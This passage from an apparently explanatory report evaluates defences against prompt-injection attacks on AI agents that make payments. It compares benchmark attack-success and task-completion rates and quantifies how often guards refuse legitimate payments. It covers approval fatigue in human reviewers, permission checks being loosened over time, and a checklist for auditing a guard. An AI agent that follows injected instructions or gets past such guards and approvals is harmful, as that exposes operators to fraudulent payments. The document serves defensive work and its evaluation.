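| KAIROS | 2.7%, 85.1% | 8.8%, 65.3% | 1.7%, 51.7% |

The agents differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are fair. All the AgentDojo results come from Hempel and colleagues. In the other two columns they measured only KAIROS, and the remaining figures come from the teams that built those benchmarks.

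On AgentDojo, KAIROS offers the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks. It completed about two more of the 97 tasks than the undefended agent, but in a single run, so the two are best treated as equal on that measure. Attacks succeeded against KAIROS in 2.7% of cases, or about 17, compared with about one case for CaMeL. None of the 17 was in the banking tasks.

To rank the defences, Hempel and colleagues multiply the share of benign tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. KAIROS scores 82.8, Progent 69.2 and CaMeL 37.9. An agent with no defence scores 43.8, which ranks it above CaMeL even though nearly half of the attacks on it succeed. That ranking makes no sense for payments, because a late payment might cost $40 and a stolen one $10,000. An operator should multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its cost before comparing guards.

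AgentDyn's results look very bad for two defences, CaMeL and Progent. Every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan along the way, for instance when a shop emails a login code during checkout, compared with only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. CaMeL writes its program at the start, so the program has no step for the login code. It completed no tasks, and a guard that refused everything would have matched its perfect security score. Ma and colleagues add that CaMeL needs policies written for each set of tasks, so missing policies may partly explain its failure. Progent had trouble choosing among the larger number of tools, and according to Li and colleagues its errors built up until it blocked almost every useful tool. It did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of the tasks.

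On AgentDyn, an agent guarded by KAIROS completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended agent when there was no attack. Under attack, it completed 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. KAIROS did no better than Progent against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks.

The invoice agent does the same short job 400 times a day, so a fixed plan would suit it. AgentDyn's findings on CaMeL therefore matter less here than they would for a general assistant.

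### Who has repeated the results

CaMeL's results in the table are worse than its reputation suggests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* credits it with stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks at comparable task performance. Hempel and colleagues enforced its policies with nobody available to approve blocked actions, and some of the lost tasks might have been completed if a person had been there to do so.

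However, Ma and colleagues also measured a large drop in benign task completion when they ran CaMeL's own code and policies on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, with five models. Completion fell by 25 to 51 percentage points, and attack success never exceeded 1.8%, even with adaptive attacks. Progent reduced completion by 4 to 11 points and let through at most 8.2% of attacks. The general pattern therefore holds outside the KAIROS paper, although the figures vary a good deal with the model.

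AutoDojo and AgentDyn support each other less than they appear to, because the two teams share three members, some of whom have also developed competing defences. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes from a separate group and tests agents with a single tool, which runs one shell command at a time. On a subset of tests where attacks often succeed, classifiers designed for chat safety still let about 44% of attacks through. Stricter instructions in the agent's prompt reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, but agents also completed fewer tasks, by an amount that varied between models. Rules about which tools an agent may call would probably do little in such a setting, because the one tool can do everything.

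The only scores for KAIROS so far come from its designers, who ran each test once on simulated tools. An operator should treat these scores as promising and repeat the tests on its own tasks.

### Why most refusals are false

The invoice operator's bigger difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose one proposed payment in 10,000 breaks the rules, and the guard catches 95% of these violations and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate payments. At 400 payments a day:

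- Violations: 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04 a day, or one every 25 days
- Violations caught: 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 a day
- False refusals: 399.96 × 0.02 ≈ 8 a day

The guard refuses about 210 legitimate payments for each violation it catches (8 ÷ 0.038), so someone who assumes a refused payment is harmless will be right 99.5% of the time.

Catching more violations barely reduces the ratio of false refusals to correct ones. A guard that caught every violation would still make 200 false refusals for each correct one. Lowering the false refusal rate to 0.5% reduces the ratio to 53 to 1. But for half of all refusals to be correct, the guard could wrongly refuse only about one legitimate payment in 10,500.

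An exact rule such as the $10,000 limit can come close to that. Most false refusals will come from stand-in rules, out-of-date lists and models that judge invoices. The operator should count refusals separately for each rule, because one bad rule may cause most of them.

### What approvers do with the refusals

If every refused payment goes to a clerk who can approve it with a click, the clerk will approve about 210 harmless payments for every one that should have been stopped. The available evidence suggests that people in this position stop checking.

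Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness; even a perfect clerk at the invoice company would approve 99.5%. In Anthropic's experiment, which is more informative, a research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

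Anthropic was about to make that classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Real clerks may well be more careful with their employer's money, and eight refusals spread over a day are less tiring than 50 in one session. Still, the effect is very large. If the guard catches 95% of violations and passes them to people who refuse 13.6%, together they stop only about 13% of violations.

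People seem to pay attention when the question matters. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Approvers should therefore receive a few substantial decisions, with the evidence on the same page.

When the invoice guard refuses a payment, a clerk should usually correct the cause instead of approving the payment. If the payment has no purchase order, an employee who knows about the goods can enter one, and the agent can propose the payment again. The guard then rechecks every rule, so a careless click cannot send money to an unknown payee.

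The operator can also measure how often the clerks notice bad payments. Suppose a manager adds one invented bad payment to the queue each week, marked so that the guard will never pay it. Clerks then see a bad payment about once in every 57 refusals, which gives them a reason to keep looking, and after a year the company has 52 test results.

### Delay, upkeep and the pressure to loosen the policy

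The guard's own checks take milliseconds, so most of the delay comes from human review. Eight false refusals at five minutes each take a clerk 40 minutes a day, and if the clerk opens the queue only at noon and at 16:00, some suppliers wait until the next morning for their money. An average over all payments doesn't show these long waits, because 98% of legitimate payments pass at once. The operator should record how long each refused payment waits, and the longest wait each week.

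Some designs also make the agent itself more expensive to run. According to its developers, CaMeL reads about 2.8 times as much text as an ordinary agent and writes 2.7 times as much, and the operator pays the model's provider for all of it.

A policy needs continual updates as suppliers change banks, departments start buying new things and limits go out of date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* similarly describes sandboxes, closed environments in which an agent can do little damage, as safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. A company that cannot spare anyone to maintain its policy should choose a simpler one with lower limits.

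Neglected policies tend to become looser, because false refusals lead people to ask for exceptions and missing rules draw no complaints. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of its command-line agent had written standing rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules cover programs that can run any code, so in practice the rules approve everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

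Suppose suppliers keep adding postage to their invoices, so the amounts no longer match the purchase orders. Staff ask the operator to accept any invoice within 10% of the purchase order. This would end the complaints, but it would also let dishonest suppliers overcharge the company by about $4,500 a day within the $50,000 limit. Adding a line for postage to each purchase order would solve most of the problem without that risk.

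Before loosening any rule, the operator should compare the old and new policies on every stored attack and on recent proposals. Exceptions should expire after a set time, so that someone has to request them again. A steady rise in the number of exceptions usually means that a rule needs rewriting.

### A checklist for judging someone else's guard

A buyer or auditor can put these questions to whoever built the guard:

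1. What exactly can the guard not protect against? A builder with no answer has probably never stated a threat model.
2. Which routes lead to each irreversible effect in this installation, and who tested them? A general diagram of the product is not enough.
3. Who holds the credential that causes the effect? If the agent can read it, the remaining answers hardly matter.
4. Who can change the policy, the limits and the code? The list should include the vendor's own staff and its update server.
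5. How large is the whole trusted computing base? Vendors like to quote the size of the rule-checking code alone.
6. What happens if someone unplugs the guard halfway through a payment? The buyer should ask to watch.
7. Can the builder replay last month's decisions on another machine and get the same answers?
8. What happens when 50 requests arrive together, each within the limit but over it in total?
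9. What does the guard do when the bank does not reply? "Try again" is a bad answer unless the bank recognises repeated orders.
10. Who attacked the guard, what did they know about it, and how many different attacks did they try? Dividing three by that number gives the failure rate that a clean result leaves open.
11. How many ordinary tasks does the agent complete with the guard and without it, on work like the buyer's own?
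12. How many refusals a day should the buyer expect, who will deal with them, and what can that person override?
13. How many exceptions do existing customers have in their policies after a year?
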